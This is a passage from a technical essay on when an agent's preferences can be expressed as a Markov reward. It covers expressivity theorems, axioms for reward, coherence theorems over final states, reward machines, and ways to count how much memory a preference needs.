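A variable discount solves this problem. If each step with the lamp on gives a reward of 2, and the discount is 0.9 on the step north but 0.45 on the step south, every policy has the right value. Pitis's procedure for constructing an "internal" process leads to the same conclusion. It merges histories that end in the same state if the agent ranks all possible continuations the same way after both. In the hall, it would separate north from south for the match reward, but not for the stakes reward.

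### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The work of Abel and colleagues shows how such failures arise when the states are given in advance. Their central example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one of the states. In a simple version, the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Write $V(i,j)$ for the value of taking action $i$ in the first state and action $j$ in the second. With a Markov reward, this value is a sum of one part that depends on $i$ and one that depends on $j$, so

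$$V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2).$$

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward expresses the task. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount or the transition probabilities doesn't help. The match reward has the same structure, with the route and the lamp in place of the two actions.

In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward on the agent's position makes those four better than all the others.

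The answer can depend on how strictly we read "express". Suppose three of the four policies in the two-state example are acceptable and only $(2,2)$ is not. If we require the acceptable ones to be equally good, the equation above makes $(2,2)$ just as good. But if we require only that they all be better than $(2,2)$, it is enough to give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it takes the first action.

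To find out how common these failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. The proportion they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The original theorem shows only that some environments have an inexpressible task of this kind. Abel and Ho's later summary overstates this by extending it to every finite environment. In an environment with a single state, we can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.

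Abel and colleagues also give a fast way to check a particular task. It treats the reward as unknown, so it automatically considers every possible re-timing that the given states allow. For each policy $\pi$, let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value of the policy is

$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

We can calculate $\rho_\pi$ from the environment alone, so each requirement that one policy be better than another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. We can then solve a linear program to find the rewards that satisfy all the requirements by the widest margin. If that margin is positive, these rewards meet every requirement, and if not, no rewards do.

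There may be too many unacceptable policies to list, but it is enough to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. We can make any policy optimal through a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state. If the acceptable policies are better than all their neighbours, a series that starts from an acceptable policy never leaves the acceptable set, so the optimal policy it ends with is acceptable. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must therefore enter the set through a neighbour. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy and worse than every acceptable one, so the starting policy is also worse than every acceptable one.

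The method runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description. The problem becomes NP-hard if the designer may use only finitely many reward values. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### Adding one bit to the state

In an appendix, Abel and colleagues consider the objection that all these failures come from requiring the reward to be Markov. They ask whether letting reward depend on history would also require changing the state space to keep the Markov property. They leave that question to later work and hold the environment's states fixed.

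If we change the state, the task of choosing each action in exactly one state becomes easy. Let the state also record the agent's previous action, which takes one bit, and give a reward of 1 whenever the new action differs from it. Because the agent alternates between the two states, both acceptable policies receive 1 at every step after the first, for a value of 9 with a discount of 0.9. The unacceptable policies receive nothing. Bowling and colleagues mention that Abel and several co-authors resolved the example with a similar construction in 2022.

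*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes this as the standard solution. Like the coffee robot's record of unserved requests, the extra bit helps a planner, but it doesn't make the original claim true, because the preference still isn't Markov relative to the states we started with.

### Axioms for a Markov reward

We can also describe, without mentioning rewards, what the claim rules out. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) start with fixed states and preferences over lotteries of finite trajectories. They add conditions to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and derive the form the utility must take.

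The first condition is memorylessness. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory that ends in some state, let $L$ and $M$ be lotteries over what happens from that state on, and write $\tau \cdot L$ for $\tau$ followed by $L$. Then

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \iff L \succsim M.$$

The match preference violates this condition. Let $L$ be a stretch with the lamp on and $M$ an equally long stretch with the lamp off. The agent prefers $L$ after going north and $M$ after going south, so no single ranking of $L$ and $M$ agrees with both preferences.

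Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfying all five conditions have a utility of the form

$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau),$$

where $t$ is a single transition and $m(t)$ is positive. The proof is short. Putting $t$ in front of every lottery doesn't change their ranking. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two expected utilities that give the same ranking differ only by a constant and a positive factor. The constant is $r(t)$ and the factor is $m(t)$.

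The factor can vary from one transition to another. The stakes reward requires this because going north makes everything that follows matter twice as much as going south does. The reward is still memoryless because the agent always prefers the lamp to be on.

To get an ordinary sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger condition, additivity. Suppose the agent chooses between two gambles. With probability $p$, the first gives $\tau_1 \cdot L$ and the second gives $\tau_1 \cdot M$. Otherwise, the first gives some lottery $N$ and the second gives some lottery $K$. Under additivity, if another trajectory $\tau_2$ ends in the same state as $\tau_1$, replacing $\tau_1$ with $\tau_2$ in both gambles doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

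The condition forces $m(t)$ to be 1, but one can restore discounting by treating it as a chance that the process ends after each step.

The stakes reward violates additivity. Let $\tau_1$ be the route north, $\tau_2$ the route south, and $p$ one half, and let $L$ and $M$ again be "lamp on" and "lamp off". Let $N$ be "south, then lamp off" and $K$ be "south, then lamp on". With $\tau_2$ in place, both gambles give $N$ and $K$ with equal chances, so the agent is indifferent between them. Additivity then requires the agent to be indifferent with $\tau_1$ in place too. There, each route is equally likely, and the choice is between "on after north, off after south" and the reverse. But the agent prefers the first, as it did when it tossed a coin at the fork.

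The fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, covers both conditions with one formula. Let $t$ be a single observation and action, and let $A$ and $B$ be lotteries over histories that might follow. The axiom requires

$$\frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t\cdot A)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t\cdot B)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}A.$$

If we write this in terms of utility and rearrange it, we get

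$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big).$$

Having $t$ happen first multiplies the difference between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(t)$. When $\gamma(t)=1$, an agent that faces $A$ and $B$ with equal chances doesn't mind which of them $t$ delays. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, fixing $\gamma(t)$ at 1 makes their axiom equivalent to additivity, and allowing any non-negative value makes it equivalent to memorylessness.

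They also explain why the task of choosing each action in exactly one state has no Markov reward. Let $A$ be "take the second action in the second state" and $B$ be "take the first action in the second state". If the agent took the first action in the first state, it prefers $A$, so the equation requires $u(A) > u(B)$. If it took the second action there, it prefers $B$, so the equation requires $u(B) > u(A)$, and no choice of $\gamma$ satisfies both inequalities.

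Risk aversion can cause a similar failure. In another of their examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it chooses the opposite of what it got, so the total is always 1. Its best choice depends on the past, and Bowling and colleagues suggest adding the relevant information to the state. If the state includes what the agent first received, a reward can make that behaviour optimal. But it can't reproduce the agent's ranking of every gamble, because penalising variance also violates independence.

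These axioms are stricter than the test we applied in the lamp world, because they compare histories of every length. Under the route reward, a longer stay in the hall is better after going north but makes no difference after going south, so the preference isn't memoryless. It passed the earlier test because the agent could never leave the hall. If the hall had an exit to somewhere without reward, the agent would want to stay after going north and would not care after going south, so a single reward at the fork could no longer replace the rewards in the hall. Whether a preference is Markov therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on the choice of state.

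A preference can also be memoryless without being representable by a single-number reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity condition and obtain rewards that are lists of numbers, where a later number matters only if the earlier ones tie. For example, a robot that would never accept any extra risk of injuring someone, however much time it saved, needs two numbers per step, one for safety and one for speed, but it doesn't need to remember earlier steps.

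### Values over final states

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's strongest condition, path-obliviousness, makes utility depend only on where a trajectory starts and ends. If an agent always starts in the same state, only the final state matters. They note that the condition suits chess or tennis but not figure skating, where the performance itself counts.

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a small coherence theorem for preferences of this kind. The theorem bears on Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because in their view coherence is about whether behaviour maximises utility over something specific. In their theorem, that is the state of the world at a final time $T$.

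In this setting, actions have deterministic results, and the agent sees the whole state and chooses each action based on that state and the time. Only final states have values, with no reward along the way. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal, so the theorem is about which policies can be optimal for some assignment of values that are not all equal.

Some policies can't be explained by a preference for some final states over others. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at every step, but its policy is to stay where it is. At the last step, an agent in state $X$ could move to $Y$ but stays, so $X$ must be at least as valuable as $Y$. An agent in $Y$ also stays, so $Y$ must be at least as valuable as $X$. The same is true of every pair, so all final states have equal value.

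For the general case, let the value of an earlier state be the best final value the agent can reach from it:

$$V_t(s)=\max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V_{t+1}(s').$$

Suppose the policy moves to $A$ from one state and to $B$ from another at the same time step, although both moves were available in both states. The policy can be optimal only if $A$ and $B$ have equal value at that time. The final states that it reaches from $A$ and from $B$ must then have equal value too. Several of these equalities can form a chain, with $X$ equal in value to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$.

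The theorem excludes exactly the policies whose choices force all final states to have the same value. For any other policy, we can group the final states that must have equal values and number the groups in an order that agrees with the policy's remaining choices. The policy is then optimal if those numbers are the values. The theorem also extends to policies that are only nearly optimal, where inconsistent choices limit how far apart two values can be.

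The theorem depends on the agent receiving no reward before the end. If we could choose rewards for earlier steps, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding the agent for following it, by enough to outweigh any difference in final value, as in Shah's construction. If there are only a few earlier rewards, the theorem still constrains what the agent does between them.

The states must also not record the past just to make the agent's choices consistent. In an example from the discussion of the theorem, a visitor can enter a building by the front door or the side door and then go to prize room A or prize room B. Suppose the visitor chooses A after using the front door and B after using the side door. If only the final room counts, these choices are inconsistent unless the rooms are equally good. But if the final states are "room A by the front door", "room A by the side door" and so on,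 the two choices are between different pairs of states, so they cannot be inconsistent. Redefining the outcomes in the same way removed the cycle from Maurice's preferences.

The match agent makes the same mistake with the lamp as the visitor. Suppose that only the lamp's position at time $T$ counts, and that the agent finds the lamp on with one step to go. It leaves the lamp on if it came from the north and turns it off if it came from the south. Wentworth and Lorell consider only policies that depend on just the current state and the time, but their argument also applies here. The agent chooses on over off in one case and off over on in the other, so it can be optimal only if both are worth the same.

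### When every ending has only one path

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out a further case in which the theorem doesn't rule out any behavior. Suppose the agent always starts in the same state, and only one path leads to each later state. We can then explain any path the agent takes by saying it wanted the ending it reached, since there was no other way to get there. The agent never faces the same pair of options in two different ways, so it can't choose inconsistently.

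The real world may be like this in microscopic detail. The laws of physics preserve information, so a different past leaves some difference in the present. Byrnes gives the example of someone who prefers never to use their pinky finger. In principle, we could restate this as an absurdly long preference about the speeds of individual air molecules on January 1, 2050.

Byrnes considered this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same ending. Someone who cares only about what a ledger says in 2050 can do whatever they like for 25 years and then break in and change it. If nobody could tamper with the ledger, Byrnes would no longer call this a preference about the distant future. He would call the ledger a way of building an agent with preferences about trajectories.

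A reply to Byrnes accepted the point but stressed that the theorem assumes the agent observes the entire state at every step. No real agent observes every molecule, so none can base its choices on differences that exist only at that level. This is a good reason not to use microscopic states, but the theorem doesn't cover an agent that observes only part of the state. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their proof breaks down if the agent is uncertain about the current state, because it no longer makes sense to assign values to earlier states in the same way. An agent with no memory of its own might also have reason to store information in the world for later use.

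Predictive states fill part of this gap. An agent can always work out its predictive state from its history, so it fully observes the decision process that these states form. The theorem applies directly where each action determines the next predictive state, as in the hall. It would need to be extended to cover random transitions, such as the one from the fork to the hall, and Wentworth and Lorell expect that extension to be easy.

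Byrnes's condition then depends on whether different histories ever lead to the same predictive state. In the lamp world they do, because nothing in the hall shows which way the agent came. If a sign in the hall permanently displayed the route, the agent would see different things after going north and after going south, so the hall would have four predictive states instead of two. The match reward would be a function of those states, and the agent's preferences would become Markov even though it wanted the same thing as before.

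If an environment displayed the complete past at every step, each history would have its own predictive state. The claim would then rule out only preferences that no reward function of history can represent. A ledger that the agent can read but never alter has the same effect for the events it records.

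## Counting the memory a preference needs beyond prediction

An agent with the match reward has to remember which route it took, which prediction doesn't require. An agent that earns a reward whenever it has pressed as many times as it has waited has to remember a number that can grow without limit. Neither preference is Markov relative to the predictive states, but the first comes much closer. We can therefore ask how much preference memory a preference needs, instead of whether it is Markov. Preference memory is what the agent must remember about the past, beyond the predictive state, to evaluate outcomes.

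### A count and an entropy

The simplest measure is the number of joint states inside each predictive state. Each lamp position contains one joint state under the lamp reward and two under the match reward, one for each route.

The other measure is the conditional entropy of the joint state $J$ given the predictive state $Z$,

$$H(J\mid Z)=-\sum_{z,j}p(z,j)\log_2 p(j\mid z).$$

This entropy is the uncertainty about the joint state that remains for someone who knows the predictive state. It is 0 bits for the lamp reward. For the match reward, it is 1 bit if the agent takes each route half the time, 0.47 bits if it goes north nine times in ten, and 0 bits if it always goes north. The count is two in all three cases, because it covers what the agent could do as well as what it does. The count describes a preference better, because the entropy measures how much memory a particular way of behaving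 uses.

If the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it has pressed as many times as it has waited, no finite number of memory states is enough. The entropy of the memory state also grows without limit, but slowly. If the agent chooses between pressing and waiting at random, the entropy is about 4.4 bits after 100 steps, and each doubling of the time adds about half a bit.

### Why the reward has to be the cheapest one

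The route reward also has two joint states per lamp position, but we can replace it with a single reward at the fork, which needs no memory in the hall. We should therefore use the smallest count among all equivalent rewards. Otherwise the count would depend on when the rewards arrive as well as on the agent's preferences.

The difference can be large. Suppose each step in the hall gives a reward of 1 if the lamp was on ten steps earlier. Predicting the upcoming rewards requires the last ten readings as well as the current one, so there are 1,024 joint states per lamp position. But giving a reward of $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$ as soon as the lamp is on leaves each policy's return unchanged and requires no memory.

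The reward that treats a history as a base-3 fraction is another example. Each digit adds a fixed amount to every later reward, so we can instead add the digit's full discounted value once, when it appears. The new reward depends only on the lamp and the step number, so we don't need a separate state for every history. After ten readings, each lamp position has one joint state instead of 1,024.

The reward $R'$ made up of gains over a fixed reference plan, which we used to test whether a preference is Markov, gives the smallest count, so we don't have to search through all equivalent rewards. Let $\tilde R$ be any reward that represents the same preference with the same discount. Two histories in the same joint state of $\tilde R$ have the same future observations and rewards, so each action has the same gain under $\tilde R$ after both, now and after any continuation. The gains under the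 original reward are a constant multiple of the gains under $\tilde R$, so $R'$ also puts the two histories in the same joint state. Therefore, no equivalent reward has coarser joint states than $R'$.

| Reward per step in the hall | Most joint states per lamp position | After minimising |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp reward | 1 | 1 |
| Route reward | 2 | 1 |
| Match reward | 2 | 2 |
| Stakes reward | 2 | 2 |
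| 1 if the lamp was on ten steps ago | 1,024 | 1 |
| 1 if the lamp is on now and was on ten steps ago | 1,024 | 512 |
| 1 if presses equal waits | No limit | No limit |

In the second-to-last row, each of the nine readings before the current one affects how much the agent will gain from having the lamp on at some later step, so moving the rewards to other steps can't remove the need to remember them. In the last row, if the agent has pressed $d \ge 1$ more times than it has waited, pressing once more and then waiting forever is worth $0.19\times0.9^d$ less than waiting forever. This loss is different for every $d$, so every equivalent reward needs infinitely many joint states.

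### Adding memory to a planning problem

Planning researchers instead began with a reward that depends on history and looked for a small state that would make it Markov. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, describe such rewards in a logic of the past, with formulas like "the goal is true now, and someone requested it one step ago". They then add true-or-false variables to the state. Together, these variables and the current state must determine whether the formula is true now. They must also determine the variables' values at the next step, much as closure under extension requires.

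*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives examples of how much memory a preference can need. One bit is enough to reward only the first time a goal comes true. Tracking whether something was true $k$ steps ago takes $k$ bits, even though the formula for that condition is short. Some of this memory may be needed only because of when the reward arrives, as in the lamp example.

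Bacchus and colleagues also distinguish the history needed to evaluate every policy from the history needed to follow the best one. Suppose a robot earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If bad weather makes delivery too risky to attempt, the robot can follow the best policy without remembering when the order came in, but comparing all policies still requires that information. The count of joint states is based on the history needed to evaluate every policy, since a preference ranks bad policies as well as good ones.

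### The product of an environment and a machine

A reward machine is a small automaton that holds the extra memory. *Reward Machines* defines one by a set of states, which we can call nodes to avoid confusion with the environment's states, and two rules. Given the current node $u$ and an event, $\delta_u$ determines the next node and $\delta_r$ determines the reward. A labelling function $L$ determines the event from the environment's state, the action and the next state.

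Two nodes are enough for the match reward. The machine starts in node N.

| Node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Agent goes north | N | 0 |
| N | Agent goes south | S | 0 |
| N | Lamp is on | N | 1 |
| N | Lamp is off | N | 0 |
| S | Lamp is on | S | 0 |
| S | Lamp is off | S | 1 |

To combine the machine with the environment, we pair each predictive state $z$ with each node $u$ and treat the pair as one state. Each step then works as follows:

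1. The agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to $z'$ with its usual probability $P(z'\mid z,a)$.
2. The labelling function gives the event $L(z,a,z')$.
3. The machine gives the reward $\delta_r(u,L(z,a,z'))$ and moves to node $u'=\delta_u(u,L(z,a,z'))$.
4. The new state is the pair $(z',u')$.

Suppose an agent at (fork, N) goes south and finds the lamp on, so the pair is now (on, S). The agent presses, earns 0 for that step, and arrives at (off, S), where it can earn 1 at every step by waiting. Three predictive states and two nodes make six pairs, but (fork, S) never occurs. The other five are (fork, N) and the four joint states in the hall.

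The reward depends only on the current pair, the action and the next state, so it is Markov on the pairs even though it isn't Markov on the predictive states. *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward machines from written task descriptions, calls the nodes "external memory". The nodes don't affect the environment's transitions, so an agent can learn those transitions once instead of relearning them for each node. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) use this to speed up learning in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*. In their version, a machine's transitions can be random, as when a key card works only on some swipes, and the agent sees the current node. If we counted the node as an observation, it would become part of the predictive state, and the preference would need no extra memory.

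We can make a finite machine as small as possible by merging nodes that give the same rewards for every future sequence of events. The result is unique except for the nodes' names. In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) build one automaton for each rewarded pattern and prove that if each automaton is minimal, their combination is minimal too, as long as it keeps track of which patterns have earned a reward. They also say that a 1996 construction by Bacchus and colleagues doesn't always give the smallest result, although its inventors had said it could.

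A minimal machine can still have more memory than the preference needs in a particular environment. Suppose a machine for the lamp reward reads the lamp once on arrival and then registers only presses. It needs two nodes to track the lamp, but the predictive state already includes the lamp's position. The number of nodes is therefore only an upper bound on the number of joint states per predictive state.

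No machine with finitely many nodes can express the reward for equal numbers of presses and waits. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters that can't go below zero. This reward needs only one counter, which holds the size of the difference, and nodes that record whether presses or waits are ahead. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack instead, and points out that a machine with two or more counters is as powerful as any computer. An infinite node count can therefore mean that a preference requires anything from remembering one growing number to running an arbitrary program.

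### Reading the memory from behaviour

An agent that simply maximises reward may reveal little about its memory. A match agent can always go north, and a stakes agent keeps the lamp on after either route. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, assume a more informative kind of agent, one that maximises the expected discounted sum of

$$r_t+\lambda\,\mathcal H(\pi_t),$$

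where $\mathcal H(\pi_t)$ is the entropy of its choice of action and $\lambda$ is the weight it puts on randomness. Such an agent sometimes takes every action after every history, but it takes better actions more often.

With $\lambda=1$ and a discount of 0.9, a match agent that finds the lamp on waits with probability 0.71 if it came from the north and 0.29 if it came from the south. For a stakes agent, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.71. For an agent with the route reward, both are 0.5. The agent's behaviour in the hall therefore depends on its route only under the match and stakes rewards, which are also the only ones that still need two joint states after minimising.

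Shehab and colleagues assume that the observer knows the environment's states and transition probabilities, the exact probability of each action after every sequence of states up to some length, and an upper limit on the number of nodes in the machine. The observer doesn't see the rewards, the nodes or the events that the machine responds to. If two histories end in the same state but lead to different action probabilities, they must have led to different nodes. The method collects such pairs and uses a logic solver to find machines and labelling functions that send the two histories in each pair to different nodes.

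Several machines can fit the same behaviour. Some differ only in the names of nodes or events. Others have different rewards but produce the same policy. To see how far the rewards can differ, let $V(h)$ be the best value the agent can achieve after history $h$, including the bonus for randomness. The optimal policy satisfies

$$R(h,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid h)+V(h)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(h')\mid h,a].$$

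The policy determines the first term on the right. The other two terms are potential-based shaping, with $\Phi=-V$. Two rewards with the same optimal policy after every history can therefore differ only by shaping, so they represent the same preference.

This helps to explain an example in the group's previous paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025). A robot should stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, while avoiding a third. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it enters the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random. The true reward machine has four nodes, but one with three nodes fits the same behaviour. When allowed four nodes, the method found more than 1,000 machines that fit.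 The three-node machine doesn't distinguish success from failure once the task has ended, but it doesn't lose any preference memory in the minimised sense, because we can give the value of all the later rewards at the moment of success, as we did for the route reward at the fork.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of $|\mathcal S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps are long enough to rule out the solver's machine if any longer history would, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is the limit on nodes. Suppose we run the true machine and the solver's machine side by side. Together with the environment, they have at most that many combined states, so a longer history must visit some combined state twice, and we can cut out the loop without changing where either machine ends up.

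For a grid of 16 cells and at most four nodes, this limit is 256 steps, but nine steps were enough in the experiments. In one task, a robot on such a grid had to go back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. The method found 12 solutions, all renamings of the true machine. In the other task, the robot patrolled four rooms in order, and the method found 36 solutions, again all renamings.

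In the patrol task, there were already 414 million pairs of histories to keep apart at a depth of nine steps. Shehab and colleagues therefore also tested a version that starts with shorter histories and queries the pairs that split the remaining candidates most evenly. In the patrol task, this version narrowed the candidates to the true machine in 96.6% of 30 trials by a depth of 13 steps, while choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates. In the pickup task, it found the true machine in all 15 trials by a depth of 12 steps.

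These are small grids with known dynamics and exact action probabilities, and Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation, not a complete practical method. Even with more data, behaviour alone can't show that the memory belongs to a preference. Any policy that gives every action positive probability after every history is optimal for the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid h)$, as setting $V=0$ in the equation shows. This is Shah's construction, adapted to an agent that randomises. For example, suppose an agent always wants the lamp on, but after going south it wrongly believes that waiting flips the lamp and pressing leaves it alone. If it never corrects this belief, it behaves exactly like the match agent.

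Shehab and colleagues distinguish memory an agent needs because it can't see the whole situation from memory it needs to keep track of a task. Their experiments isolate the second kind by letting the agent see the full environment state. Other definitions combine the two. For example, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) calls a reward machine "perfect" if its node, together with the latest observation and action, predicts the next observation and the reward as accurately as the full history does.

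In one of their tests, an agent must remember an object near the start to turn the correct way at a distant junction. If the object stays where it is, the agent can go back and look at it, so the predictive state includes the object and the task needs no preference memory. The task can still be hard to learn. Without an exploration bonus, three of the five types of memory network they tested did no better than chance.

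### Do natural preferences need little memory?

One might accept that preferences depend on the past but propose that natural ones depend on it only slightly. Some examples fit this well, and others don't:

| Preference | What to remember | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee only after a request | Whether a request is waiting | 2 |
| Have a book read every year | Whether a year has been missed, and whether anyone has read it this year | 3 |
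| Patrol four rooms in order | Which room comes next | 4 |
| Take a pill once every eight hours | Minutes since the last pill | About 480 |
| Get home without repeating a street | Which of the town's 50 streets are used | Up to $2^{50}$ |
| Give two children equal numbers of turns | How many turns one child is ahead | No limit |

The driver's and the parent's preferences are natural, so the proposal is false if it covers every natural preference. It may be true of most of them, but the literature doesn't contain enough evidence to tell. Brafman and colleagues list a dozen patterns that a designer might want to reward, and nearly all of them need only a bit or two of memory or a short countdown, but these examples suit a particular logic. Thiébaux and colleagues note that the logic of the past that Bacchus and colleagues used can't express a reward for taking equal numbers of steps to the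 left and right, and they decline to speculate about how much this matters for planning.

A small count would still be informative if someone fixed the observations and the limit in advance. There are 2,048 histories that end after ten lamp readings, so there are $2^{2048}$ ways to say which of two actions is better after each one. If the answer can depend only on the lamp and the route, there are four situations to distinguish and only 16 ways. An observer who has seen what the agent prefers in those four situations can predict its preference after every other history, and a single exception would refute the claim. The limit has to be a definite number, because for any finite record of behaviour there is some finite machine that fits it.

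A small count wouldn't show that the agent pursues goals in the world, or that its preferences are sensible. The robot that only twitches needs no preference memory. A robot that twitches according to a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones needs only about 10 bits, to remember which step it is on, although writing down the list takes about 1,000 bits. To rule out such preferences, we would have to measure the length of their description as well as the memory they require.

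### Description length and the choice of language

This idea came up in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. One participant argued that any system optimises something under some way of encoding outcomes, so being an optimiser is relative to an encoding. Another replied that the choice of encoding matters little. We can think of an encoding as a programming language, and the description length of a goal as the length of the shortest program for it. If a translator of length $c$ lets language 1 run programs written in language 2, then

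$$K_1(x)\le K_2(x)+c,$$

where $K_1(x)$ and $K_2(x)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs for $x$ in the two languages.

The second participant then considered an agent that follows moral rules. Restating its rules as a goal about the history of the universe would probably take about $2^{10^{80}}$ bits. A language in which that goal was short would need a translator of about the same length, so no physical system could use it. The same goals would therefore be natural in every language that a physical system could use.

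The first participant objected that the inequality gives only an upper limit, and that two languages with a fairly short translator can still give very different description lengths. If we halve a goal's prior probability for each extra bit of description, a difference of 100 bits changes its odds by a factor of $2^{100}$. The participant also doubted that it would take close to $2^{10^{80}}$ bits to describe an existing system that seems to pursue some garbled goal about the history of the world.

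The inequality is correct, but the objection is stronger. In Shah's construction, adding a few lines to a program for the policy gives a program for the utility. If a robot's controller fits in a gigabyte, so does a utility over the robot's own histories that its behaviour maximises. The astronomical figure might be right for a rule restated in terms of air molecules in 2050, but that restatement is unnecessary.

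When two preferences are both simple, switching to a language only a one-line translation away can reverse which is simpler. In a language with words for "on", "off", "north" and "south", the lamp reward is "on", while the match reward is "on if north, off if south". In a language that has "match" and "mismatch" in place of "on" and "off", the match reward is "match", while the lamp reward is "match if north, mismatch if south".

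The count of joint states avoids this problem because it compares groupings of histories, which stay the same whatever we call them. In either language, the match reward has two joint states per lamp position and the lamp reward has one. But the count depends on what the agent can observe. If a sign in the hall showed the route, the match reward would also have only one joint state per lamp position.
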